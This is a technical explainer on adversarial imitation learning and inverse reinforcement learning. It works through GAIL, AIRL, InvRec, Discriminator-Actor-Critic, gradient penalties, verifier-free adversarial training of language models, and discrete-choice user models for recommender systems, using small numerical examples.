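A simple policy update multiplies each item's probability by e^(r/2), where r is the item's log-ratio reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. Multiplying changes A's probability from 0.333 to 0.333 × 1.449 = 0.483, B's to 0.258 and C's to 0.183. After rescaling, they are 0.523, 0.279 and 0.198. The discriminator then has to adjust to the new policy, which changes the rewards.

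| Stage | Policy's shares (A, B, C) | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.677, 0.375, 0.231 | 0.742, −0.511, −1.204 |
| After one update | 0.523, 0.279, 0.198 | 0.572, 0.417, 0.336 | 0.292, −0.335, −0.681 |
| After two | 0.616, 0.241, 0.143 | 0.532, 0.454, 0.411 | 0.128, −0.185, −0.359 |
| End point | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

Each update halves the gaps between the rewards. At the end, the policy's shares match the shopper's, the discriminator can do no better than chance, and every item has a reward of zero. The other two formulas also give every item the same reward, −0.693 for log D and 0.693 for −log(1 − D).

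This is a complete success for imitation but fails to recover the shopper's preferences. If the shop saves the final discriminator and A then sells out, the saved reward is the same for B and C, even though the shopper clicks B twice as often. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward for this reason, and Kang likewise does not count GAIL as a method for recovering rewards. Ho and Ermon wanted to learn the policy and had never promised a reward.

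Training seldom stops exactly at the end point, and the rewards that remain can be misleading. Suppose the policy overshoots and picks items A, B and C with shares of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The rewards are then −0.134 for A, 0.288 for B and 0.693 for C, so the shopper's least favourite item earns the most. This happens because the log ratio shows how the policy should change at that moment rather than what the shopper likes.

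What happened to the informative solution that the derivation started from? It depended on the entropy bonus. A policy with a bonus of weight λ stops changing when

$$r(a)=\lambda\log\pi(a)+\text{constant}$$

because beyond that point, any further gain in reward costs just as much in randomness. With λ at 1, the reward has to keep differences as large as those in log π. With λ at 0, it has to be constant over all the actions that the policy uses. Ho and Ermon set λ to 0 on every task except Reacher, where they also tried 0.001 and 0.01. At 0.001, the final rewards of A and C in the example would differ by about 0.002.

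### Putting the policy inside the discriminator

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proposed a remedy that takes one extra term. A policy outputs the probability of each of its actions, so the discriminator has no need to learn that number and can simply use it. In the single-action version, which Fu and colleagues wrote down, the discriminator is

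$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

and training adjusts only the function f. The best D is still p_user/(p_user + p_policy), so e^f has to equal p_user, whatever the policy is doing. In the example, f is log 0.7 = −0.357 for A, log 0.2 = −1.609 for B and log 0.1 = −2.303 for C.

The table of updates confirms this. With the new discriminator, the log-ratio reward equals f − log π, so adding log π to the reward in any row should give f. For A, that is 0.742 − 1.099 = −0.357 at the start and 0 − 0.357 = −0.357 at the end. The policy's reward still falls to zero, but f stays the same and can be saved. If A sells out, f still puts B ahead of C by two to one.

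Finn and colleagues originally wrote the discriminator for whole sequences of states and actions. It avoids computing the huge denominator of the maximum-entropy formula, usually written Z, by treating Z as one more number to fit. They proved that the best-fitting Z is a sample-based estimate of the true denominator, that the discriminator's gradient equals that of maximum-entropy IRL, and that the policy's objective is the learned reward plus entropy. Adversarial training with this discriminator is therefore a sample-based way of doing maximum-entropy IRL. The −log π term in the policy's reward also restores the entropy bonus at full weight.

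Finn and colleagues did not run any experiments, and when Fu and colleagues implemented the whole-sequence version, it performed badly because judging entire sequences gave a noisy training signal. On a simulated four-legged robot it scored 461, compared with 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the demonstrator. Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), judges single steps and scored 1,239. On a running robot, AIRL scored 1,840 and GAIL 1,643. AIRL therefore keeps a reward with little loss in imitation performance. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) still uses a discriminator of the same form.

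Finn and colleagues raise the objection that if the policy's probabilities are known, one could fit them to the record directly, as behavioural cloning does. This works in the three-item example, where counting clicks gives the same f without a discriminator. They argue that adversarial training helps in harder cases, where the model is too simple to reproduce everything the demonstrator does. Direct fitting then spreads probability over all of the demonstrator's habits and much of the space between them, including behaviour that nobody showed, while adversarial training tends to reproduce fewer habits but copy them well. They also expect it to be less prone to the compounding errors of cloning.

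With more than one page, f becomes harder to interpret. Until the policy visits each page as often as the shopper does, f also includes the difference in how often they visit. Once the visits match, f equals the logarithm of the shopper's probability of each action on that page. Fu and colleagues show that this is the action's advantage, which is how much the action's value, including all later rewards, exceeds the page's overall value. As in maximum-entropy IRL, f therefore cannot separate B's own appeal from that of the accessory page it leads to, which is why AIRL has another version whose reward depends only on the state.

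## What does the critic do, and how is the whole system trained?

A discriminator's reward covers only the action just taken. If a recommender shows a page that resembles the demonstrator's work but makes the shopper leave, any harm appears only later, as lower or missing rewards. Systems like InvRec therefore also train a critic, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come.

The discriminator scores the current state and action. The critic takes a state and predicts the total discounted reward that the current policy will collect from there. The actor is the network that represents the policy, and it alone chooses actions. After training, a shop needs to run only the actor.

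The critic learns to predict sums of the discriminator's rewards and has no other information about what shoppers want. If the discriminator gives a kind of page too high a reward, the critic will overestimate the value of whatever leads to it. The critic's predictions also go out of date each time the discriminator changes, which happens every round in adversarial training.

### One round of InvRec

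In InvRec, the recommender is the agent and the shopper is part of the environment. Chen and colleagues trained it in VirtualTB, a simulator of shoppers on Taobao. The state includes 88 binary numbers for a shopper's fixed traits and three numbers for interests that can change during the visit. Another 27 numbers describe each item, including its price and sales volume. VirtualTB has no official demonstrator, so Chen and colleagues first trained a separate recommender by ordinary reinforcement learning and used its actions as the demonstrations.

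Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The actor makes recommendations, and the system records the visits.
2. The discriminator takes a gradient step on those recommendations and the demonstrator's.
3. The actor makes more recommendations. Each one earns the simulator's own reward plus log D.
4. The system uses the critic's predictions to turn these rewards into advantages, which measure how much better each recommendation did than expected.
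5. The actor takes several small steps towards recommendations with positive advantages. Steps 3 to 5 repeat a few times before the next round.

Step 4 uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which comes from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). Its standard form is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda_g)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

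where V is the critic's prediction. Each δ compares the prediction for one page with the reward that arrived plus the prediction for the next page. The advantage A adds up the present δ and the later ones with shrinking weights. Here is an invented visit of three pages, with γ at 0.9:

| Page | Reward | Critic's prediction | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.18 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
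| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.30 |

If λ_g is 0, the first recommendation has an advantage of −0.18, and training makes it less likely. That result depends heavily on the critic's prediction of 0.8 for the second page, which turned out too low. If λ_g is 1, the predictions for later pages cancel out, and the advantage is the actual discounted total, 0.58, minus the predicted 0.4. Training then makes the same recommendation more likely. But that total comes from a single visit, which may have gone unusually well. InvRec sets λ_g to 0.97, which gives an advantage of 0.16 here. This relies mostly on what happened in the visit and uses the critic to remove a little of the noise.

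Step 5 uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. Let k be the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(k_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(k_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

With InvRec's ε of 0.2, if an action had a probability of 0.30 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.36 adds nothing more to the objective. If its advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.24 adds nothing more. The actor trains on the same visits four times, and without the clip a few lucky visits could change it a lot. The clip only removes the gain from going further, so updates driven by other actions can still push the probability past 0.36. Chen and colleagues describe ε as the maximum change that one update can make, which is therefore not strictly true.

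The InvRec paper gives the standard PPO objective but changes the formula for δ. Its δ already contains the sum of all later rewards, and the advantage then adds those sums together. On the most natural reading, the first recommendation above would get an advantage of 0.76 instead of 0.16. The paper's critic also takes the action as an input. If such a critic were perfectly accurate, subtracting its prediction would give every recommendation an average advantage of zero, and the actor would learn nothing. The algorithm listing has no step that trains the critic. The system can't be rebuilt from the paper alone, though the code may well do all of this in the usual way.

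Chen and colleagues also tried 36 combinations of λ_g and ε. The simulator's click-through rate ranged only from 0.626 to 0.643, while the 95 percent interval around each figure was about ±0.06. The pair they chose had the highest rate, but the experiment gives hardly any reason to prefer it. The 2021 paper reports the same 36 figures for the behaviour-tendency model, which has larger networks and a different reward, so at least one of the two tables probably doesn't show results for the model it appears with.

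### Why the length of a visit matters

The choice of reward formula can lead a policy to end visits early or to drag them out. Suppose the discriminator outputs 0.4 at every step. Without discounting, the totals are:

| Reward | Ten steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| log D | −9.2 | −2.7 |
| −log(1 − D) | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −4.1 | −1.2 |

Under log D the policy gets a higher total reward by stopping after three steps, while under −log(1 − D) it gets a higher total by continuing, regardless of how long the demonstrator's visits lasted. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced the problem to an unstated assumption that every step after the end of a visit has zero reward, which is better than the negative rewards of log D but worse than the positive rewards of −log(1 − D). The log ratio helps because it can take either sign. Early in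 training, however, the discriminator easily recognises the policy's clumsy actions, so most rewards are negative and the policy may learn to end visits early before it learns to imitate the demonstrator.

They also showed that a policy can collect more reward than the demonstrator. In shop terms, suppose the demonstrator always goes from a search page to a product page and then to the checkout, while the policy returns once from the product page to the search page. The best discriminator gives the first move 0.5, the final move 2/3 and the move back 0. With a reward of −log(1 − D) and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the total discounted reward is 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the detour. The move back has zero reward, but it lets the policy collect the reward for the first move twice.

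Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant 0.5 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose task ends when it falls. The robot then received a reward of 0.69 at every step, whatever it did. The policy still reached about a third of the demonstrator's score and beat behavioural cloning, without using any demonstrations. A good GAIL score on a task like this is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything useful.

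To fix this, they give the end of a visit its own reward. After the last real step, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves. One extra input marks this state, and the discriminator learns a value for it from both the demonstrator's records and the policy's. If the total is taken over ten steps and the demonstrator's visits last for all ten, a policy that stops after three spends the other seven in a state the demonstrator has not yet reached. If the discriminator gives that state 0.1, the total reward under log D is now −18.9 for stopping early and −9.2 for staying. If the demonstrator's visits instead end after three steps and the absorbing state gets 0.9, the total reward under −log(1 − D) is 17.7 for stopping on time and 5.1 for continuing.

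Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible, using 600 demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality. The policy failed completely with −log(1 − D) as the reward and no absorbing state, while their full method learned the task quickly.

InvRec has no such remedy, and its log D term always favours a shorter visit. The simulator's own reward, which is up to 10 points a step, can offset this. InvRec's click-through rate is also divided by the number of steps, so it would not fall if the recommender drove shoppers away sooner but maintained the average per step.

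The behaviour-tendency model adopts the absorbing state and the extra input that marks it. Chen and colleagues write the complete reward as

$$r_n=\lambda_i\,(r+b)+r_e,\qquad b=\sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma^{k}\,r_{\text{end}}$$

where r is the log ratio for the present step, r_end is the learned reward of the absorbing state, r_e is the environment's own reward and λ_i is a weight, which they set to 1. The sum b is the learnable term. Kostrikov and colleagues add it only at the final step, but the 2021 formula has no such restriction. With the paper's γ of 0.995 the sum is 199 times the absorbing state's reward. Even a reward of 0.01 there would add about 2 points to every step, which would make long visits attractive again.

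The 2021 paper adds that this term is unstable in practice, so the system samples rewards from stored data. Kostrikov and colleagues also found that calculating the infinite sum directly was much less stable than letting the agent experience the absorbing state. Yet the 2021 algorithm still has a step that calculates the reward from the full formula.

Chen and colleagues also justify the learnable term by saying that the logarithm is undefined when D is 0 or 1. Adding a finite number to minus infinity doesn't fix that, but keeping D strictly between 0 and 1 does, and their model also does this. They associate log D with survival tasks, where an agent should last as long as possible, although Kostrikov and colleagues found that log D makes policies collapse on those tasks. They also call r_e reward shaping, but r_e is the environment's own reward, which can change which policy is best, so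 it is not shaping in the strict sense. Neither of their systems learns from demonstrations alone.

### Learning from old recommendations

InvRec lists its need for large amounts of data as a weakness and suggests off-policy learning as a solution. An off-policy method can learn from actions taken by earlier versions of the policy, which an on-policy method discards after each update. Discriminator-Actor-Critic stores every step in a replay buffer and trains its actor and critic with TD3, an off-policy algorithm. Each time it takes an old step from the buffer, it recalculates the reward with the latest discriminator, because the original reward is out of date. This reduced the practice needed by an average factor of ten compared with GAIL. The saving matters most for real robots and real shops, where each step of practice takes time or annoys a customer.

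The discriminator trains from the same buffer, so it compares the demonstrator with a mixture of all past policies, although in theory it should use only the current one. To correct this, each stored example is multiplied by an importance weight, which is how often the current policy makes that choice divided by how often the choice appears in the buffer. In the earlier three-item example, the policy chose C on 33.3 percent of visits at the start and on 14.3 percent after two updates. If the buffer holds equal numbers of clicks from both stages, 23.8 percent of them are on C, so each stored click on C should count as 0.143/0.238 = 0.60 of a click.

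In a real shop, neither share is known. Kostrikov and colleagues warned that estimating them could make the discriminator's updates erratic, and found that training worked well without the weights. The 2021 paper includes the weights in its loss but leaves them out of the gradient for updating the discriminator, so the algorithm as printed seems to train without them too.

Chen and colleagues describe the behaviour-tendency model as off-policy, but only its discriminator is. They kept PPO for the actor, and the algorithm collects new visits from the current policy before every policy update. It also recalculates rewards for a batch of stored steps, but they don't show how the actor uses them. The buffer may reduce how much new data the discriminator needs, but the tenfold saving came from a method whose actor also learned from the buffer, so there's no reason to expect it here.

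### The Wasserstein distance and the gradient penalty

A discriminator can also be too accurate to guide the policy. Suppose the demonstrator recommends only items that cost 10 dollars, while the policy recommends only items that cost 11. A perfect discriminator separates them without error, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2, its maximum. If the policy moves to items that cost 50 dollars, the divergence is still log 2, so the policy gets no signal that 11 was closer.

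The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, measures how much probability has to move and how far. It is 1 in the first case and 40 in the second. Computing it directly is usually infeasible, but *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) uses an equivalent form:

$$W=\max_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[f]$$

The maximum is over all functions f whose slope never exceeds 1, a restriction called the Lipschitz constraint. In the example, f can be minus the price, which gives −10 + 11 = 1 and −10 + 50 = 40. Without a limit on the slope, doubling f would double the result. A network used as f outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability, and the objective contains no logarithms.

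How does one limit a neural network's slope? The 2017 method forced every weight of the network into a fixed interval, which its own inventors called "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". If the interval is wide, training takes a long time, and if it is narrow, the gradients can vanish. It also biases the network towards functions that are too simple, as *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced the intervals with a gradient penalty. The score network then minimises

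$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[f]+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\lVert\nabla f(\hat x)\rVert-1)^2\big]$$

The last term grows when the slope differs from 1. It applies at points on straight lines between real and generated examples, because checking the slope everywhere is impossible. According to *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), the weight κ balances strict enforcement against flexibility.

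Chen and colleagues present the behaviour-tendency model as using a Wasserstein GAN. With D high for the demonstrator, and with signs to match, the discriminator's final objective in the paper is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{buffer}}\big[w\log(1-D)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}\big[(\lVert\nabla D\rVert-1)^2\big]$$

where w is the importance weight. (I.e., the paper's loss without its entropy term, which doesn't depend on D.) The first two terms are GAIL's logistic loss, so this is GAIL with a gradient penalty, and the objective does not estimate a Wasserstein distance. The penalty also applies only at the demonstrator's own actions, not on the lines in between. And since D is a probability, it can't keep a slope of 1 across any gap wider than one unit.

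Adding the penalty to a logistic loss is still sensible. Kostrikov and colleagues did the same because a discriminator that trains on a buffer easily overfits. They also cited earlier evidence that the penalty stabilises ordinary adversarial networks. The 2021 paper credits them with minimising a Wasserstein distance, but they did not claim to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the Lipschitz constraint is hard to enforce and may prevent their model from converging.

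### What makes training fail

In the largest test of these choices, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten robot-control tasks and varied over 50 settings, often at random. They confirmed that −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards on tasks where good episodes last longer, and that this advantage disappeared once they added absorbing states. PPO needed far more practice than the off-policy algorithms. The discriminator did best with the largest possible replay buffer.

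Some of their other results were less expected. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to prevent overfitting in any network, often worked about as well as the gradient penalty. On the four easiest tasks, which earlier papers had often relied on, the discriminator needed none of these methods. Without them, though, its best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Rescaling the inputs to a common range often mattered more than the choice of reward or algorithm, and could help or hurt depending on the task. So when one paper's method beats another's, part of the difference may come from details that neither paper discusses.

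Orsini and colleagues also compared demonstrations by people with demonstrations by trained programs, on two tasks. With human demonstrations, the discriminator had to be smaller and needed more protection from overfitting, and −log(1 − D) replaced the log ratio as the best reward. Two tasks are a small sample, but the result suggests that InvRec's settings may not suit human users, because Chen and colleagues chose them using a program as the demonstrator.

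Advice from one set of tasks doesn't transfer reliably to another. Spectral normalisation, which limits the slope by rescaling each layer's weights, worked best overall in Orsini and colleagues' experiments. In 2025, Chirra and colleagues reused their settings for three small video games. GAIL with spectral normalisation averaged 0.32, on a scale where 1 is the demonstrator's score, compared with 0.85 for GAIL with no protection against overfitting.

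Chirra and colleagues blame much of the instability on the reward formula. The best one from their language-model search is

$$r(x)=\tfrac12\,\sigma(x)\,\big(\tanh x+1\big)$$

where x is the log ratio and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It always lies between 0 and 1. In their runs, a log ratio near −2 was typical of random behaviour. GAIL's reward there is 0.127, which is 18 percent of what it pays for matching the demonstrator exactly. The new formula pays 0.002, under 1 percent of its own reward for an exact match, so a policy gains almost nothing from random actions.

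At the other extreme, −log(1 − D) has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when D is 0.99 and 9.2 when D is 0.9999, so an overconfident discriminator can produce a huge reward for a poor action. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a method that clips such rewards. Orsini and colleagues had also tried clipping and saw only small gains with this formula.

A stable training curve doesn't guarantee a good policy either. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) used GAIL and PPO to train a policy for a table game in which a peg strikes a ball. Over about five million steps, the discriminator's loss stayed near 0.68 and its accuracy between 55 and 60 percent, which is close to chance. The policy played badly, even though a successful policy would also keep the discriminator close to chance. The researchers probed the discriminator and found that its score fell steadily as the peg moved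 away from the ball. It had learned a real feature of good play, but its scores varied so little that the policy learned little from them.

The training techniques from 2018 are still in use. *ADP* (2026) uses PPO, a replay buffer for the discriminator and a gradient penalty to train a simulated humanoid to walk. Its discriminator uses a squared-error loss with targets of +1 and −1 instead of a logarithmic loss.

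### Adversarial training for language models

Language models can learn in the same way from example answers, but the discriminator may then be too weak rather than too strong. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that with a single discriminator update per policy step, the discriminator lags behind the policy and its rewards become noisy. The paper addresses this with replay buffers, clipped rewards and several discriminator updates per step, which is nearly the opposite of the very low learning rates that worked for Orsini and colleagues.

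In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained language models to reason using only questions and expert answers as training data, with no program to check whether an answer is right. The same model serves as both the policy and the discriminator, which they call a critic. The policy writes out its reasoning and an answer. The critic receives the policy's answer and the expert's, reasons about both, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie.

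A simpler version of the critic judged one answer at a time, and the policy received a reward of 1 if the verdict was "expert" and 0 otherwise. This reward becomes noisy as the policy improves and its answers become hard to tell from the expert's. GAIL's discriminator would then output 0.5 for every action, so the reward would at least be constant. A language model that has to give a verdict guesses at random, so the same answer can receive 1 on one occasion and 0 on the next.

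Letting the discriminator declare a tie solves this. On mathematics problems, a tie gives the discriminator a reward of 0.55 and the policy 0.6, while a correct pick gives the discriminator 1. The discriminator therefore does better by picking an answer only if it has more than a 55 percent chance of being right. If the two answers are equally good, it does better to declare a tie, and the policy gets a steady 0.6. In training, the share of ties settled at around 70 percent after about 150 steps.

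The system has no critic in the sense of a network that predicts future reward. It uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that generates a group of answers to the same question, here 16, and takes their average reward as the baseline. If 4 of the 16 pass for the expert's (reward 1), 8 tie (0.6) and 4 fail (0), the average is 0.55. Subtracting it from each reward gives advantages of 0.45, 0.05 and −0.55. This is simple for a language model, which can answer one question as often as needed. A recommender can't show a real shopper 16 different pages at the same moment of the same visit, so it still needs a critic or a simulator.

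Half of the discriminator's comparisons come from a replay buffer of all the policy's past answers. Without the buffer, the policy cycled through a few tricks, returning to each one after the discriminator had forgotten it. The discriminator's reward began to swing wildly after about 300 steps, and eventually the discriminator rated every comparison a tie. Discriminator-Actor-Critic used a replay buffer for a different purpose, to reduce the amount of practice the policy needed.

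Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured accuracy on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 41.3% |
| Separate models for the two roles | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| One answer at a time | 36.9% |
| No reasoning before the verdict | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the first two drops could be due to chance, but the last two are more convincing. Without the buffer, adversarial training did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on the expert answers, which reached 35.7 percent.

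The full system produced large gains. The table below compares it with the best alternative that also had no checker, and with reinforcement learning that had one.

| Task and model size | Best alternative without a checker | Cai and colleagues | With a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

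Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four numbers to make 24. The poetry figure is how often GPT-5 chose the model's poem over the human original, so it reflects one language model's judgments. The learned reward was almost as good as a perfect checker on Countdown, but it fell nearly nine points short on DeepMath, where judging an answer can be as hard as finding it.

The discriminator is also useful after training. When the 7-billion-parameter model writes 16 answers to a DeepMath problem and its discriminator selects one in a knockout tournament, accuracy rises from about 58 to 68 percent. GAIL's final discriminator could not be used this way because it scores everything alike once training has converged.

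Training is slower than with a checker. Each step takes 15 to 32 percent longer, and on Countdown the system needed more steps to reach a similar accuracy because the discriminator has to learn its task first. Training is also not fully stable. On poetry, the rewards of both roles kept oscillating, although the poems improved overall. Cai and colleagues also found that the discriminator may prefer very different answers at different points in training, and they could not extract a fixed set of standards from it.

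## What changes when the user is modelled as the agent?

InvRec's discriminator scores recommendations, not a shopper's clicks. If the shopper is treated as the agent instead, the click is the action and the inferred reward is meant to be the shopper's own. *MTRec* (2025), which presents a recommender of the same name, calls this kind of reward user-centric and the kind inferred from recommendations system-centric.

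| | Recommender as agent | User as agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | The shopper's traits and interests | The user's past clicks and what is on the screen |
| Action | Recommend an item | Click an item, or click nothing |
| Demonstrator | A good recommender | The user |
| Records needed | What the good recommender showed to whom | What each user saw and what they clicked |
| A high reward means | A good recommender would do this | The user seems to like this |
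| Main uses | Training a recommender by imitation | Simulating users, scoring items, describing users |

The two designs are easy to confuse because papers on both describe learning from user behaviour. Xiaocong Chen and colleagues write that InvRec extracts its reward from what users do, but it learned that reward from demonstrations by a program trained in VirtualTB, using a hand-written reward that counts clicks.

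A system-centred reward makes sense when a shop already has a recommender worth copying, such as a skilled bookseller whose judgment nobody can write down. *Beyond Static LLM Policies* (2025) also takes this approach, using a discriminator to compare the recommender being trained with an expert one. A user-centred reward can be learned without a good recommender, but it requires a theory of how users choose.

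### A shopper choosing from a page

Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed such a theory in *Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System*. (This is Xinshi Chen, not the Xiaocong Chen of InvRec.) In their GAN user model, the system shows a page of items and the user clicks one or none. The model treats not clicking as choosing an extra item that is on every page.

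The state is the ordered list of the user's past clicks, which a small network summarises by giving each recent position its own weights. A second network takes this summary and an item's features, and outputs the reward r(s,a). The reward depends on the history because tastes change. For example, someone may ignore a singer until they hear one song, then want more, and eventually get bored.

On each page, the user picks click probabilities φ that maximise

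$$\sum_i \phi_i\,r(s,a_i)-\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_i \phi_i\log\phi_i$$

The second part is an entropy bonus, and a smaller η makes the user's choices more random. Xinshi Chen and colleagues set η to 1, since rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing η. The modelled user never looks ahead, so if a shopper clicks B only to reach the accessory page, the model can explain the click only by giving B itself a higher reward.

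Neither r nor φ is known, so the two play a game:

$$\min_r\max_\phi\ \sum_t\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\phi}[r(s_t,a)]+\tfrac{1}{\eta}H(\phi)-r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

where $a_t$ is the recorded click. Training pushes r to give real clicks more reward than simulated ones, and pushes φ to close the gap. The reward network therefore does the discriminator's job, although its output is not a probability. Apart from the sign, this is the contest that Ho and Ermon started from, applied to one page at a time.

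### Why the game turns into curve fitting

Xinshi Chen and colleagues proved two lemmas that make the game unnecessary. Lemma 1 gives the user's best φ in closed form. Add a multiplier μ that keeps the probabilities summing to one, and set the derivative for each item to zero:

$$r_i-\tfrac{1}{\eta}(\log\phi_i+1)-\mu=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi_i=\frac{e^{\eta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta r_j}}$$

This is the maximum-entropy formula again, also called a softmax.

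The lemma also shows that a quite different user would produce the same clicks. This user adds a random number to each item's ηr and always picks the highest total. The random numbers are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, under which a number is below x with probability exp(−e⁻ˣ). Fix item i's number at ε. A rival j then loses with probability exp(−e^(−(ε + ηr_i − ηr_j))). Multiplying over the rivals, averaging over ε and substituting y = e^(−ε) leaves

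$$\int_0^\infty e^{-Qy}\,dy=\frac{1}{Q},\qquad Q=\sum_j e^{\eta(r_j-r_i)}$$

which is the softmax. Economists have used this discrete-choice model since the 1970s. The clicks alone can't tell us whether a shopper is deliberately trying things out or has tastes that waver from one moment to the next.

Lemma 2 puts the softmax back into the game. Since log φ_i equals ηr_i minus the logarithm of the denominator, most of the terms cancel, and the inner maximum is just that logarithm divided by η. What remains is

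$$\min_r\ \sum_t\Big(\tfrac{1}{\eta}\log\sum_i e^{\eta r(s_t,a_i)}-r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

Each term is −1/η times the log probability of a recorded click, so minimising the sum fits a discrete-choice model by ordinary maximum likelihood. The proof assumes that φ can take any value on any page, which might not hold if φ is a small network. But φ doesn't need its own network, because the softmax gives it directly from r.

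The shopper clicks A, B and C with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With η set to 1 and every reward starting at zero, the model predicts a third of the clicks for each item, and the average loss is log 3, or 1.099. The slope of the loss with respect to each item's reward is the item's predicted share minus its observed share, which is −0.367 for A, 0.133 for B and 0.233 for C. One downhill step of size 1 gives rewards of 0.367, −0.133 and −0.233. The predicted shares are then 0.464, 0.281 and 0.255, and the loss is 0.928. Further steps bring the shares to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the loss to 0.802. The rewards end at log 0.7, log 0.2 and log 0.1, plus a shared constant, so unlike GAIL's they don't vanish when the fit succeeds.

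Later work has dropped the game altogether. *GraphRAG-IRL* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the films a person rated highly as demonstrations. A network scores the next film the person chose along with a random sample of others, and training maximises the softmax probability of the chosen film. The paper describes this ranking loss as formally equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL with a single step.

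### Items nobody saw

The sum in the softmax runs over the items on the page, so the data must show which items the user saw but did not choose. According to Xinshi Chen and colleagues, none of the public datasets has this information. For several of these datasets, they made up the missing pages from films released in the month before the user's rating, nine songs with the nearest timestamps, or nine nearby businesses. Only their private data, from Ant Financial's news service, had logs of what users saw. The random samples in *GraphRAG-IRL* raise the same problem.

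A wrong assumption about which options were on the page changes the learned reward. Suppose C was on the page in only half of the visits, but the researcher assumes it was always there. On pages without C, the softmax gives A 78 percent of the clicks and B 22 percent. Over all visits, B then gets 21.1 percent and C gets 5 percent. The fit would put B ahead of C by more than four to one, although the shopper clicks B only twice as often as C when both are available. The estimate is wrong because visits where C was missing are counted as visits where the shopper chose not to click it.

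### Training a recommender on the simulated shopper

Real customers would soon leave a shop that showed them random pages, so the fitted user model can take their place. The recommender picks a page, the simulated user clicks according to φ, the click joins the history, and the recommender receives r. Xinshi Chen and colleagues assume that the recommender's reward equals the user's, though they note that one could add the company's profit. Unlike the simulated user, the recommender looks ahead by maximising the discounted total reward over many pages.

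Choosing five items out of 1,000 allows about 8 trillion pages. To avoid checking them all, the recommender uses a cascade of five Q-networks, which estimate the total future reward of a choice. It uses the first network to pick one item, assuming the other four will be the best available, then the second network to pick an item to go with the first, and so on. This takes at most 5,000 evaluations per page.

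Using the learned reward this way can distort recommendations, because clicks determine the reward only up to an additive constant that can differ from one history to another. If we add 5 to every reward for shoppers who have already bought a book, the model fits the clicks just as well, but a recommender that maximises total reward over a visit could greatly increase its total by steering everyone towards books.

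Economists usually resolve this ambiguity with a normalisation, such as giving the choice of doing nothing a reward of zero in every state. Xinshi Chen and colleagues allow a version of this, in which the reward for not clicking is a single learned constant. They also allow not clicking to be treated as an item whose features are all zero, but the network can then give it different rewards after different histories, so the ambiguity remains. The constant has a drawback too, since it assumes that not clicking is worth the same to a newcomer as to someone who has been scrolling for an hour.

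### Where an adversary still helps

The lemmas depend on Shannon entropy. If the bonus is instead minus the sum of the squared probabilities, the user becomes more decisive. With rewards of 3, 1 and 0 and η at 1, a softmax user clicks the best item 84 percent of the time, while the decisive user always clicks it. Xinshi Chen and colleagues trained r and φ in alternation for the decisive user, starting from the softmax solution because the game can be unstable. On the one dataset where they compare the two, the decisive model predicted clicks somewhat better. The game isn't strictly necessary even here, since on a single page one can calculate the user's best response exactly and fit r to it.

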